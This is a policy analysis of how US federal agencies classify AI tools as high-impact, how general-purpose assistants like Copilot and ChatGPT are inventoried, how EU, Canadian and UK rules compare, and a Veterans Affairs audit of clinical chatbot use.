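An agency that had not finished the safeguards for a tool labelled high-impact by 3 April 2026 could stop using it or waive the missing safeguards. It could also return the tool to a pilot or find that it was not high-impact. Either of these last two steps let staff keep using the tool without a waiver or the full set of safeguards. Both can be justified, since some tools need more trials and some labels are wrong.

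For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. The table compares some of their replies with the inventories.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses. Four others moved from deployed to pre-deployment or retired |
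| Environmental Protection Agency | It was confirming the status of its uses and would correct any problems | A records management system lost the label. The one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
| Labor | It had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | One high-impact use, software that removes personal information |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring still in progress and no completed independent review |
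| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired. Two other uses had no information about appeals |
| General Services Administration | It had not had to end any use | No risk levels at all |

Veterans Affairs did the most work. Its 90 entries include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. The four tools it moved out of deployment no longer had to meet the requirements. That is how the rule should work if staff stopped using them, but readers can't check this from the inventory.

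The Environmental Protection Agency's change looks like a plausible correction, since software that manages records may have little effect on anyone's rights. But FedScoop reports no specific reason for the change. The Department of Energy, which took the label off two general-purpose assistants at a national laboratory, did not reply.

Justice, Commerce, Transportation, HHS and Homeland Security had posted no updates by then. Homeland Security had been operating in a limited way for more than 50 days because of a partial government shutdown. Darrell West, a senior fellow at Brookings, rejected this as an excuse, since the department had known the date for a year.

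### Homeland Security's July revision

Homeland Security posted its revised inventory in July 2026, and FedScoop compared it with the January version. The department did not reply to questions before publication.

Customs and Border Protection labelled its mobile identity tool for travellers high-impact and filled in the safeguard entries. In July it reversed the label and erased those entries, so the public can no longer read them. The agency may have cleared the fields simply because they no longer applied. Tom Bowman, policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, called the tool's entry possibly the most troubling in the set, because the agency had done the work and then deleted the evidence.

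The department did explain another downgrade. Immigration officers use the Consular Consolidated Database, with facial recognition, to look for fraud in visa applications. Homeland Security now considers the tool an advanced search function and says its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. Readers can at least dispute that explanation, for example by asking what happens to an applicant whose face matches someone else's record.

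Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) kept the high-impact label on its licence-plate tool but moved the tool back to a pilot in July 2026, ten months after it went into operation. It also deleted the safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress", and gave no reason. The move back to a pilot would make sense if ICE had limited the tool to a few offices, but nothing in the revised entry indicates that it did.

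Listing an AI use at the wrong stage can have the same effect as choosing the wrong label. ICE had listed a translation service for immigration interviews as in development, but the July version gives a start date of June 2025. For about a year, the public inventory left the service out of the deployed uses that require safeguard information. Bowman nonetheless praised the corrected entry, which names the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to address them.

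The Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, raised the label on one screening tool, "Answer Engine," to high-impact and supplied information on its safeguards. The agency gave no reason for the change and described an appeal process as not applicable. Bowman welcomed the new label but worried that the tool could lead to someone missing a flight or being held.

Homeland Security also retired four tools, three of them high-impact. The best known is ICE's "Hurricane Score", which rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. According to Just Security, the department's chief AI officer found in a 2024 review that ICE was not testing the score enough for bias. Further tests found no demographic bias, and ICE agreed to keep testing. ICE had used the score since February 2019 and has not explained why it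 stopped. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not helped as ICE intended.

The other high-impact tools retired were a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water and ICE's résumé screener. Four tools are too few to show that the duties caused the retirements. But an agency was supposed to stop using a tool if it could not finish the safeguards, and ICE may have stopped for that reason.

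### What happens when the label stays

Agencies have more reason to remove a label when it creates more work in practice. According to Brookings, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Brookings counted "in process" as missing, which is fair for tools already in use.

AI Analytics found that agencies had left about 71% of the safeguard fields blank across all 445 high-impact uses, and that only 16 uses had an established appeal process. These figures overstate the problem because they include tools in development, for which OMB does not require the information. An agency may also have done the work without filling in the field. Homeland Security has since filled in some of its blank fields in a July revision.

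The FBI kept the label on nine deployed tools, all for law enforcement and most from outside vendors. According to an outside analysis reported in Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up*, none had completed the required steps as the deadline approached. The FBI was not yet in breach, since agencies had until April. The Justice Department responded to criticism of its inventory by saying that its review was rigorous and that the law limits what it can publish. In late 2024 its inspector general reported that vendors may build AI into products without giving the FBI the technical details it needs to verify them.

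A common excuse for removing a high-impact label is that the tool's output is not a principal basis for any decision. The FBI's treatment of facial recognition undercuts this excuse. Its policy is that a match is only an investigative lead and never probable cause for an arrest, so it could have used ICE's reasoning to avoid the label, but it labelled facial recognition high-impact.

ICE kept the label on Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. Officers had been using it since May 2025, but in January 2026 ICE had still not finished the impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process. The department acknowledged that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" behind the app, according to MeriTalk.

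The tax inspector general found a milder version of the same problem at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that only one of five cases had documents describing how staff tested the AI. IRS staff told the auditors that they had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks. The agency accepted the recommendations and promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact tools by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline.

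So far, agencies appear to have been able to keep a label, leave the safeguards unfinished and go on using the tool. That weakens the motive to remove labels, because an office that expects no penalty gains little by removing one. Bad publicity may be a stronger motive than penalties. Reporters can easily write about a high-impact tool with nine unfinished safeguards, but a tool without the label has no safeguard fields to fill in.

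### Evasion, correction or poor records

Agencies may be evading the duties, correcting labels that were wrong, or keeping poor records. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Timing | Direction | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Just before the duties apply, and mostly for tools with unfinished safeguards | Almost all down | Stock phrases or none, with no change in how staff use the tool |
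| Honest correction | After a review, a new definition or a change to the tool | Both ways, but mostly down if the first labels were too broad | Specific facts about what staff do with the output |
| Poor record-keeping | Whenever someone updates the form | Both ways for slips, down for blank fields | Missing or contradictory |

The timing of label removals is weak evidence that agencies are avoiding the duties. Several agencies removed labels around April 2026, according to FedScoop, which is consistent with evasion. But OMB had told agencies to update their inventories to reflect the deadline, so honest corrections would have appeared at the same time. An office that has to write an impact assessment for a records system also has a good reason to check whether the system needs one.

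How much work the agency had left is a better clue. ICE had finished none of the safeguards for its licence-plate tool when it moved the tool to a pilot, which fits evasion. Customs and Border Protection had already filled in the entries for its mobile identity tool, so it had less to gain by removing the label, although it would no longer have to keep up the monitoring or offer appeals.

The direction of the changes is consistent with agencies avoiding the duties, but also with agencies correcting their labels. OMB's lists presume that whole categories are high-impact, so agencies that review their uses carefully will mostly remove labels. The 2025 definition is also narrower in some respects than the old ones. In the 2025 inventory, 262 uses are labelled high-impact and have no matching entry that carried or gained the label. Even if many of those are old tools under new names, agencies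 determined to avoid the duties would not have labelled so many.

Citing "principal basis" proves little either way, because it is the legal test and an honest official has to cite it too. Facts that an outsider could check are better evidence. Homeland Security gave such facts for its photo check in 2024, explaining that applicants could ignore the warning and that the permit decision did not rely on it. HHS described what its software extracts from the notices but not how staff use the results. Customs and Border Protection gave no facts for its mobile identity tool.

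Poor record-keeping is the best-supported explanation, because some of the errors benefit nobody. Brookings found that one office had listed what appears to be a single Justice Department tool, PATTERN, as high-impact, while another had listed it as not high-impact. The tool predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has helped determine who is eligible for early release. An office trying to hide it would be unlikely to have left the other entry in place. GAO found that the IRS inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said they had under contract to help build criminal cases, and that over a quarter of its entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency.

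Inconsistent readings of the rule also produce label changes that look suspicious. In the 2025 inventories, ICE removed the label whenever it thought an output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the label on similar uses while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. Its approach was closer to OMB's wording. If Customs and Border Protection later adopted ICE's reading, that could explain the mobile identity downgrade even if the agency had no wish to hide the tool, though the effect on travellers would be the same.

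The evidence suggests that poor records are a widespread problem and that a few label changes were honest corrections. It is still reasonable to suspect evasion with particular tools, especially the licence-plate reader. Proving it would take internal documents showing that officials lowered a label because they could not finish the safeguards, or an audit of how staff used the tool before and after the change, and neither has become public. An official with a deadline can also persuade herself that a tool is only advisory, and no document would record that as evasion.

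### Why a determination leaves less of a trail than a waiver

Only a handful of agencies have declared waivers, and most do not mention them at all. The Department of Energy is one of the few with a waiver in use, according to FedScoop. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory use the tool it covers to search documents for lessons from past work, and the department's chief AI officer waived the independent review. The department does not label the tool high-impact, and if that label is right, the tool did not need a waiver.

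Agencies needed far more leeway in 2024. *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024), a blog post by the company BABL AI, reports that OMB granted one-year extensions for 206 uses that year. The first release of the 2024 inventory had 227 labelled uses, so if the two counts cover the same tools, about nine in ten needed more time. Some agencies have since caught up, as Veterans Affairs reported in April. It still seems unlikely that almost every agency finished almost every safeguard in a year, especially when so many inventories had gaps.

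Agencies may issue few waivers partly because a waiver creates more paperwork and publicity than a determination. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and a justification for both, and OMB promised detailed instructions. Its 2025 reporting guidance gives those instructions only for waivers, with an online form and a publication date of 3 April 2026. Even if an agency keeps a tool secret, it must publish the number of practices it has waived for that tool. The guidance's inventory fields include a multiple-choice question on whether a use is high-impact, but no field for the reason.

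The difference grows after the decision, because the agency must keep reporting on testing, monitoring and appeals for a deployed tool with a waiver, but not for one with a determination. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, complained to FedScoop that agencies do not fully describe their analyses or explain their exceptions, so outsiders cannot check them.

Suppose the benefits office had reached 3 April 2026 with every safeguard in place for its fraud suggestions except the independent review. Its choices would have left very different traces:

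| What the office does | What a claimants' group could learn |
|---|---|
| Waives the review | Nobody outside the project reviewed the tool, and why. The other safeguards remain in the inventory |
| Finds that the tool is not high-impact | The office presumed the tool was high-impact and then decided otherwise, perhaps with a sentence of explanation |
| Returns the tool to a pilot | The tool is a pilot |
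| Leaves the review "in progress" | The review is unfinished and the office is still using the tool, although OMB told agencies to stop |

The waiver gives the group the most information to use and exposes the office to the most criticism. An office that discloses a small gap is therefore worse off than one that removes the label, even if both have done the same work.

Publishing the date of each label change would help as much as publishing the reason. The inventory form has a field for when a tool went into operation but none for when its label changed, so FedScoop's reporters had to compare old and new versions line by line. In December 2024, DHS committed to publishing a log of edits made between its annual updates. A log that gave the date of each change, the old and new labels, and the state of the safeguards on that day would let readers compare the timing of every downgrade with the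 state of the safeguards. An agency could also use it to show that it had corrected an honest mistake.

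## How general-purpose assistants are recorded and classified

Most of the tools described so far do one job, such as flagging claims or reading licence plates, but a general-purpose assistant can do many. An official can use ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot to tidy an email and then to summarise an asylum file. Since all four governments consider what officials use AI for, the right treatment of an assistant can change from one request to the next.

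### How many officials have one

According to FedScoop, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest US agencies had reported giving a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. He was referring to a group of 24 agencies, so that would be at least 19. This is hard to take literally, because Brookings counts only 13 agencies with more than 15,000 employees among those that filed inventories, and several of the 24, such as the National Science Foundation, employ far fewer than 10,000 people. Ueland may have included contractors.

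Low prices helped these assistants spread through government. Under its OneGov programme, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates software prices for the whole government, and until September 2026 an agency could have ChatGPT for $1. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies now pay half price for what they use, with no platform fee or minimum spend. OpenAI says that more than a million government employees have access. The new deal is also open to state, local and tribal governments, which raises the number of people who could have access to about 23 million. Neither figure measures how many people use ChatGPT.

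GSA also runs USAi, a shared platform on which agencies can try out AI models. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports that the platform was free from August 2025, but that agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) quotes Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's work on AI architecture, as saying that GSA handles "most of the boring work", meaning purchasing and testing. GSA can do that work once for all agencies, but it can't classify their uses, because the label depends on what each agency's staff do with the answers. Agencies that pay by usage should at least be able to see how heavily their staff rely on assistants, though not for what.

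Some departments have built their own assistants. The Department of Energy's Joulix, a set of tools that includes a chatbot called EnerGPT, had 21,000 users by July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Energy expects $74M in annual savings from new AI and data tools* (2026). Veterans Affairs offers VA GPT to all its employees. The Pentagon planned to add ChatGPT to its GenAI.mil platform in early July, according to Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). The Department of Defense files no inventory of its AI uses, so its assistants are missing from every federal count.

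In the United Kingdom, the Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for a three-month trial in late 2024, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot and found that Copilot could save time and that users liked it. But users reported invented answers throughout the pilot, and staff seemed less likely to use Copilot if their managers were hesitant. In Canada, Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the federal government's IT, offers an in-house assistant called CANChat.

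### Twenty everyday uses

Most entries in American AI inventories describe one use each. In 2025, OMB decided that separate entries were "impracticable" for AI in ordinary commercial products, and it listed twenty common uses that an agency may certify together and report once, even if many offices have them.

| Kind of work | Uses on OMB's list |
|---|---|
| Writing and reading | Drafting documents, briefings or communications; improving written communications; AI tools in word processors; summarising the key points of a long report |
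| Meetings, time and email | Scheduling internal meetings; logging time spent on tasks; transcribing or summarising virtual meetings and interviews; sorting incoming email |
| Information | Searching agency information; turning data into charts; curating news |
| IT | Generating code; managing security controls; sorting help-desk tickets; unlocking devices by face |
| Publicity | Editing images and video; scheduling and managing social media posts |
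| Travel and stores | Planning routes; booking travel; cataloguing items in a storeroom |

An agency must give a use on the list its own entry only if it determines that the use is high-impact. A general-purpose assistant can do about half of the twenty listed uses, so an agency that buys one product may tick many lines.

The form has very little room for detail. OSHRC (2025), a copy filled in by a small commission that hears workplace safety disputes, has columns for the use, commercial examples, whether the agency uses AI this way, the product's name and a rough number of users. OMB's examples for drafting documents are ChatGPT and Gemini. The form has no column for the risk tier, so an assistant on this list is not classified as either high-impact or not high-impact. It also has no columns for personal information or the subject of the documents, which would help a reader guess how risky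 the use is.

Some agencies report only AI uses that are on the commercial list. The US International Trade Commission, which investigates whether imports harm American industries, found no others, according to its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026). It ticked eleven lines on the list, nine of them for Copilot, each with between 1 and 100 users. The inventory doesn't show whether the same people do all nine Copilot tasks or a separate group does each. Staff summarising trade journals would also be reported in the same way as staff summarising evidence that a company submitted in a tariff case.

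Separate individual and consolidated lists are new. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) page has both for 2025, but only an individual list for 2024. Before the change, an agency that wanted to disclose its chatbots had to give them an ordinary entry. DHS (2025), an archived copy of Homeland Security's inventory, has an entry for "Commercial Generative AI for Text Generation" that covered the whole department's day-to-day use of such tools. Like the consolidated lists, this entry grouped many uses together, but it at least had a description.

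### What the statute leaves out

The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 made the inventories a legal requirement. Its definition of an AI system excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded", and gives a word processor and a map navigation system as examples.

The scope of this exclusion is debatable. The spelling checker in Word is clearly embedded AI, while ChatGPT is not, because little of it would remain without the AI. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is harder to classify because it works inside Word and Outlook, but Microsoft sells it as an AI assistant. In its 2024 guidance on buying AI, since replaced, OMB suggested asking whether a product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes apart from its AI. Office software meets both criteria, while an assistant bought as an add-on meets the first but arguably not the second.

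OMB has not used the exclusion to drop these products from its reporting rules. It says statutory obligations prevent agencies from omitting the twenty uses entirely, and it also wants them to inventory AI inside other applications. To OMB's credit, the bulk list therefore discloses more than the narrowest reading of the statute requires.

### Two Copilot labels at the Department of Energy

Until April 2026, the Department of Energy labelled two Copilot deployments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee high-impact. These were Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, which staff can use to build their own chatbots and automated assistants. The department then changed both to not high-impact, which exempted them from the minimum practices. FedScoop describes them as the department's two deployed high-impact uses, so the change apparently left it with no tool in operation that had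 to meet those practices. The department gave FedScoop no explanation.

Both labels are understandable. Safeguards seem necessary if Copilot is judged by everything staff might do with it, from drafting a newsletter to ranking job applicants, but not if it is judged by what they mostly do with it. OMB's definition fits the second approach better, because it depends on whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, which nobody can determine for a whole office suite. On that view, the laboratory was right to drop a blanket label, but it should then have checked whether anyone there uses Copilot for something on OMB's presumed list, such as screening applicants, and given that use its own entry. Nothing published shows whether the laboratory did this.

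A use that loses the high-impact label can also be reported more simply. A high-impact use must have its own entry, but an ordinary Copilot deployment can go on the bulk list. DOE already publishes one spreadsheet of individual uses and another with estimated licence counts for each commercial category. If the department moved the Oak Ridge deployments to the second spreadsheet, it would no longer publish their descriptions or labels.

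### The same products at other agencies

Agencies differ on where to record general-purpose assistants. Government Executive counted 102 individually reported uses that run on a version of Copilot, about 3% of the 2025 inventory, and 25 that mention Anthropic's Claude. Other agencies include the same products only on the commercial list.

| Agency | Product | Where it appears | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
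| Energy, Oak Ridge | Copilot for Microsoft 365, Copilot Studio | Individual entries | High-impact, then not |
| Health and Human Services, Office for Civil Rights | ChatGPT, Outlook Copilot | Individual entries, as pilots | Not high-impact |
| Health and Human Services | "xAI gov" | Commercial list | None |
| Veterans Affairs | VA GPT | Individual entry | Not high-impact |
| International Trade Commission | Copilot for Microsoft 365 | Commercial list | None |

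According to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*, the civil rights office at HHS uses ChatGPT in investigations to put legal concepts into plain language and find patterns in court rulings on Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. It uses Copilot to answer the public faster. The office listed both uses under law enforcement and gave the problem as a staffing shortage. It could perhaps have described the same work as summarising reports and drafting communications, and certified it in bulk. Because it listed each use separately, an outsider can ask whether the outcome of a complainant's case depends on ChatGPT's analysis of the rulings.

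Another product at the same department shows how the bulk list can miss a use. The department certified "xAI gov", from Elon Musk's AI company, for first drafts and social media posts. Its RealFood.gov website also directs the public to xAI's chatbot, Grok, for questions about food and health, a use that FedScoop found missing from the inventory. Officials may have thought that linking to another company's chatbot is not a government use of AI. That is arguable, but a visitor who follows the link from a government website might not see the difference.

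Veterans Affairs usually applies the high-impact label readily, and it gives the label to its public chatbot on VA.gov, according to Air Force Times. VA OIG (2026), an audit by the department's inspector general, found that the department did not give the label to its staff chatbots, VA GPT and Copilot Chat. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the department also put none of its uses in the "presumed high-impact but determined not" category. Its inventory therefore does not show whether the department presumed that the staff chatbots were high-impact and then decided otherwise.

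### Which duties still apply

An assistant without a label still has to meet ordinary security and privacy rules. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) notes that M-25-21 also requires each agency to have a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. For most assistants, this policy is the main safeguard specific to AI. It restricts what staff may do, so it depends on staff reading it and on somebody checking that they follow it.

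Auditors may find it difficult to check how an agency used an assistant. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises agencies that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, which an agency would have to preserve. Whether a prompt or an answer is a record depends partly on whether the agency relies on it in making decisions. That is close to the question of whether an AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision, and the same office may be answering both. If officials believe that a summary only helped them navigate a file, they can reasonably conclude that it needs neither a label nor preservation. Even when a draft is a record, staff may be allowed to destroy it once the next version exists, so an auditor who later wants to compare the AI's draft with the official's letter may find only the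 letter.

### The European Union: who changed the purpose?

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. The company that makes a model must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build products on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties are the same whatever a benefits office does with the model, so the office can't use them to judge how risky its own use is.

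A product built on such a model, like ChatGPT, is a general-purpose AI system. It becomes high-risk only if its intended purpose is on the Act's list. Officials at the benefits office might paste applications into an assistant instead of buying the summary and fraud tool. Under Article 25, which expressly covers general-purpose systems, the office would become the provider if it gave the assistant a listed purpose.

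Much then depends on what the supplier intended. If the supplier clearly excluded decisions about benefits, the office has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider. It would then have to manage risks, produce technical documentation and complete a formal assessment for a system whose inner workings it can't see. If the supplier advertised the assistant to benefits offices, it intended that use from the start and should have classified the assistant as high-risk. The classification also depends on what the official asks for. Asking only for a summary may fall within the exemption for preparatory tasks, but asking whether the claimant seems honest is probably profiling, for which no exemption is available. It is less clear whether one official's unapproved experiment counts as a change made by the office.

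A cautious authority will forbid staff to use assistants for anything on the list. That is sensible, but nothing would appear in the EU database even if staff disobeyed.

### Canada: any contribution to a decision

Canada's position is the simplest. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide on the use of generative AI treats drafting an email as low-risk and calls for more care where an output could affect the public. It says the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to generative tools that make or influence administrative decisions, for example by summarising a client's data. It also warns that these tools may not suit such decisions, partly because departments would struggle to explain the results.

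So the benefits office would have to complete the questionnaire before officials used an assistant to summarise claims, whether or not they also read the original applications. They could keep using it for emails without completing the questionnaire. The obligation is clear, but the assessment is designed for a system that a department plans, builds or buys, and launches. An official can start using a chat window that is already on the desktop without any planning or launch.

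### The United Kingdom: the same test as any other tool

The British transparency standard applies the same test to office assistants as to other tools. A department that uses Copilot for emails and meeting notes does not need to publish a record, because the tool neither significantly influences a decision with public effect nor interacts directly with the public. If a team starts using it to summarise claims for the officials who decide them, the use resembles one of the government's examples of a tool in scope, and the department should publish a record. A chatbot that answers the public's questions is also in scope.

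A department can publish the record only if it knows the team's habits have changed. The standard relies on a member of staff to list the department's tools, and that person will probably list Copilot once, as office software.

### The case for reporting assistants in bulk

OMB reasonably calls individual reporting "impracticable." Suppose an agency has 500 offices and each uses an assistant for five of the listed tasks. Reporting each office's uses individually would produce 2,500 entries, more than two thirds as many as the whole federal inventory for 2025. Nearly all would be about emails and meeting notes, and a reader looking for the office that uses AI to assess asylum claims would have to search through them. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* says the benefit of the commercial category is that it lets agencies concentrate individual reporting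 on mission-specific and high-impact uses.

GAO found that reported uses of generative AI at the 11 agencies it studied rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Of the 2024 uses, 61% supported internal operations.

The risk from a general-purpose assistant comes from particular uses, so it makes sense to attach the duties to those uses. Labelling the whole product would not work, because an agency that treated every assistant as high-impact would need an appeals process for outputs that mostly affect nobody, and tests that reflect real use for a tool with thousands of uses. Staff would wait months for help with their letters, or use assistants on their own phones, where the agency has no control over the data.

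The argument depends on the exception for high-impact uses, which works only if someone notices such a use. When an agency buys a fraud tool, there is a contract, a project and a manager who has to fill in a form, but there may be none of these when an official starts pasting claims into an assistant the agency already has.

OMB's list makes such a change harder to spot because it groups uses by task and leaves out the subject. Summarising a long report is on the list whether the report is about office furniture or a claimant's medical history. Yet in 2024 OMB argued that a summarising program needs very different tests for news articles and for veterans' benefits applications. A column on the form showing whether staff do the task with files about individual people would bring the list into line with that argument. An agency that answered yes would have a reason to find out which office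 was doing it.

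## Which risks from general-purpose assistants would classification catch?

The best real-world test so far comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It gives staff two general-purpose assistants, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which they may use with patient information. The department labelled neither high-impact. Its inspector general examined how health staff use them and published a warning in January 2026 and a full report in June.

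### The audit at Veterans Affairs

For VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), inspectors read policies, internal messages and minutes, and interviewed leaders of the health service and the IT office. They also examined an app, built by two employees, where colleagues share prompts, the instructions a user types into an assistant. The inspectors started in October 2025 and finished their analysis in February 2026, after losing more than three weeks to a government shutdown.

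The app held 135 prompts, and the inspectors judged 79 to be clinical: 56 for drafting clinical notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and six for other purposes. People chose which prompts to share, so these numbers do not measure how often clinicians use the assistants, and the department has no way to measure that. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) corrects a figure of more than 15,000 staff users that appeared in some coverage. Reporters seem to have added the active users of two online discussion sites. Some people may belong to both sites, and some may never have used an assistant for a patient.

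The inspectors compared the assistants with Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. The department labels the scribe high-impact, so the department must test it before launch, assess its impact and monitor it. Most of the clinical prompts served much the same purpose without these safeguards. Department leaders told the inspectors that the assistants were like search engines, and stressed each user's responsibility. The inspectors called the search engine comparison flawed, because a search engine finds links while an assistant writes new text, such as an entry in a patient's record.

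The leaders' comparison works for a clinician who asks about a drug's side effects and then checks the source, but not for a note, because the next doctor, who was not at the visit, may rely on it to treat the patient. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical documents in which 1.5% of sentences contained inventions and 3.5% of the sentences that mattered in the source were missing. The researchers considered 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions major. At those rates, 1,000 sentences would contain six or seven major inventions, and every 1,000 source sentences that mattered would yield about six major omissions. Clinicians may catch many of these errors, but the department had no system for finding out whether they did.

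The health service shares an incident reporting system with the Defense Department, and it receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and a manager could file a mistake under its effect on the patient. VA also cannot tell afterwards which records staff wrote with AI. VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the January warning, had already reported that there was no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks. The inspectors did not check AI-drafted notes against what happened at the visits, so the audit shows missing safeguards, not harm to patients.

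The department knew about this use. Its AI teams gave presentations on generative AI in health care, hosted the prompt collections and drafted instructions for writing clinical documents with VA GPT. It could have given "drafting clinical notes" its own inventory entry and label without changing how it treated the rest of the product. Leaders told the inspectors that they had put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical, and one said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". OMB asked for something close to this in 2025, but it also asked for safeguards in proportion to the risk.

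The inspectors also used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents and other evidence for this audit. They state that this use is not high-impact because AI is not the principal basis for their decisions. A clinician could make the same argument about using AI for a note. But the inspectors used prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and they checked the output against the source material before taking responsibility for it. The department could not show that its clinicians did the same.

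In May 2026 the health service accepted two of the three recommendations outright and one "in principle". It gave April 2027 as the target date for all three:

- **Permitted uses.** A working group will write guidance on clinical use of general-purpose assistants, with technical controls and penalties for inappropriate use. This is the recommendation it accepted in principle.
- **Safeguards.** The inspectors asked it to evaluate whether to adapt the scribe's safeguards for the assistants. It promised tests before deployment, impact assessments and monitoring when staff use such tools in clinical work.
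- **Incident reports.** It will add AI to its patient safety systems and train staff to recognise AI-related errors.

The department could do all of this without applying the high-impact label, and patients would lose little if the safeguards are real. It is less certain that the department will follow through. Bureaucracy Times reports that the chief AI officer announced his departure in March and that the under secretary who signed the reply resigned in July.

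The label doesn't seem to have stopped clinicians from using the scribe. In *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*, Robles (2026) reports that the department wants a contract to extend the scribe across the organisation.

### The benefits official opens a chat window

Suppose the benefits office never buys its summary and fraud tool. Instead, an official pastes applications into the assistant already on her computer and gives it a little more to do each month.

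| What the official does | United States | European Union | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishes a letter about a decision she has already made | No label | Not high-risk | No questionnaire | No record |
| Asks for a summary of an application, then reads the application | No label, though on the broader reading someone must explain why in writing | Probably exempt as preparation | Questionnaire | Record |
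| Asks whether the claimant's figures look suspicious | High-impact if the answer mainly determines whom she checks | High-risk, probably as profiling | Questionnaire covers this use too | Record covers this use too |
| Stops opening applications and decides from the summary | High-impact | Summary loses its exemption | New answers, perhaps a higher level | Updated record |

The duties in Canada and the United Kingdom begin earliest, when she asks for the first summary. The American duties may not begin until she has been doing this for months. Nothing that happens between one row and the next would alert anybody, because she uses the same login and software under the same contract. In all four systems, the rule makes no difference until somebody learns what she is doing.

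Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an assistant could count as high-risk before anyone uses it. If its provider presents it as useful for almost everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, argues instead that the user of a tool like Copilot or ChatGPT determines its purpose and may therefore take on the provider's obligations. The Commission's reading fits the EU AI Act better, because the Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends.

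It would also immediately make many office assistants high-risk. Suppliers can avoid that by clearly excluding the listed uses in every contract and brochure, and many probably will. An office that then uses the assistant for an excluded purpose becomes the provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when that happens. The exclusion clauses would at least give offices a clear instruction to pass on to their staff, which the American label does not.

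### Use that drifts into sensitive work

This happened at Veterans Affairs, and in principle it is the risk that classification handles best. All four tests cover a tool whose use changes. Agencies still need a way to notice the change, and the assistant's logs could provide one.

A random sample of prompts would find common misuse but could miss rare misuse. If 3% of an office's prompts contain a claimant's application, a reviewer who reads 200 random prompts has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one. If only 0.5% do, the chance falls to about 63%. Searching the logs for something that appears in every application, such as a claim number, would work better and would spare reviewers reading colleagues' emails.

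### The same error in many offices

An assistant makes the same mistakes wherever people use it. Suppose a model overlooks a dependent child in one application out of 200, and 30 offices each use it to summarise 2,000 applications a year. Each office gets ten wrong summaries a year, which it could easily blame on ordinary carelessness. Across all the offices, 300 families a year may receive too little money for the same reason.

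None of the four tests is designed to detect this, since each covers one use or one system at a time. A high-impact label would make each office test its own use, but ten errors in 2,000 are hard to find, and nobody has to add them up across offices. The American inventories and British records name products or suppliers, so once somebody has found the fault, a reader could look for other offices that might have it. The American bulk list has too little detail to help much.

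The government's shared AI purchasing deals had more than 3.4 million users in May, according to an official cited in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026). At Veterans Affairs, staff copied prompts from one another through the prompt app. The department did not evaluate any of them centrally, although research on medical AI has found that a prompt's wording strongly affects errors. One badly written prompt could leave the same gap in notes at dozens of hospitals.

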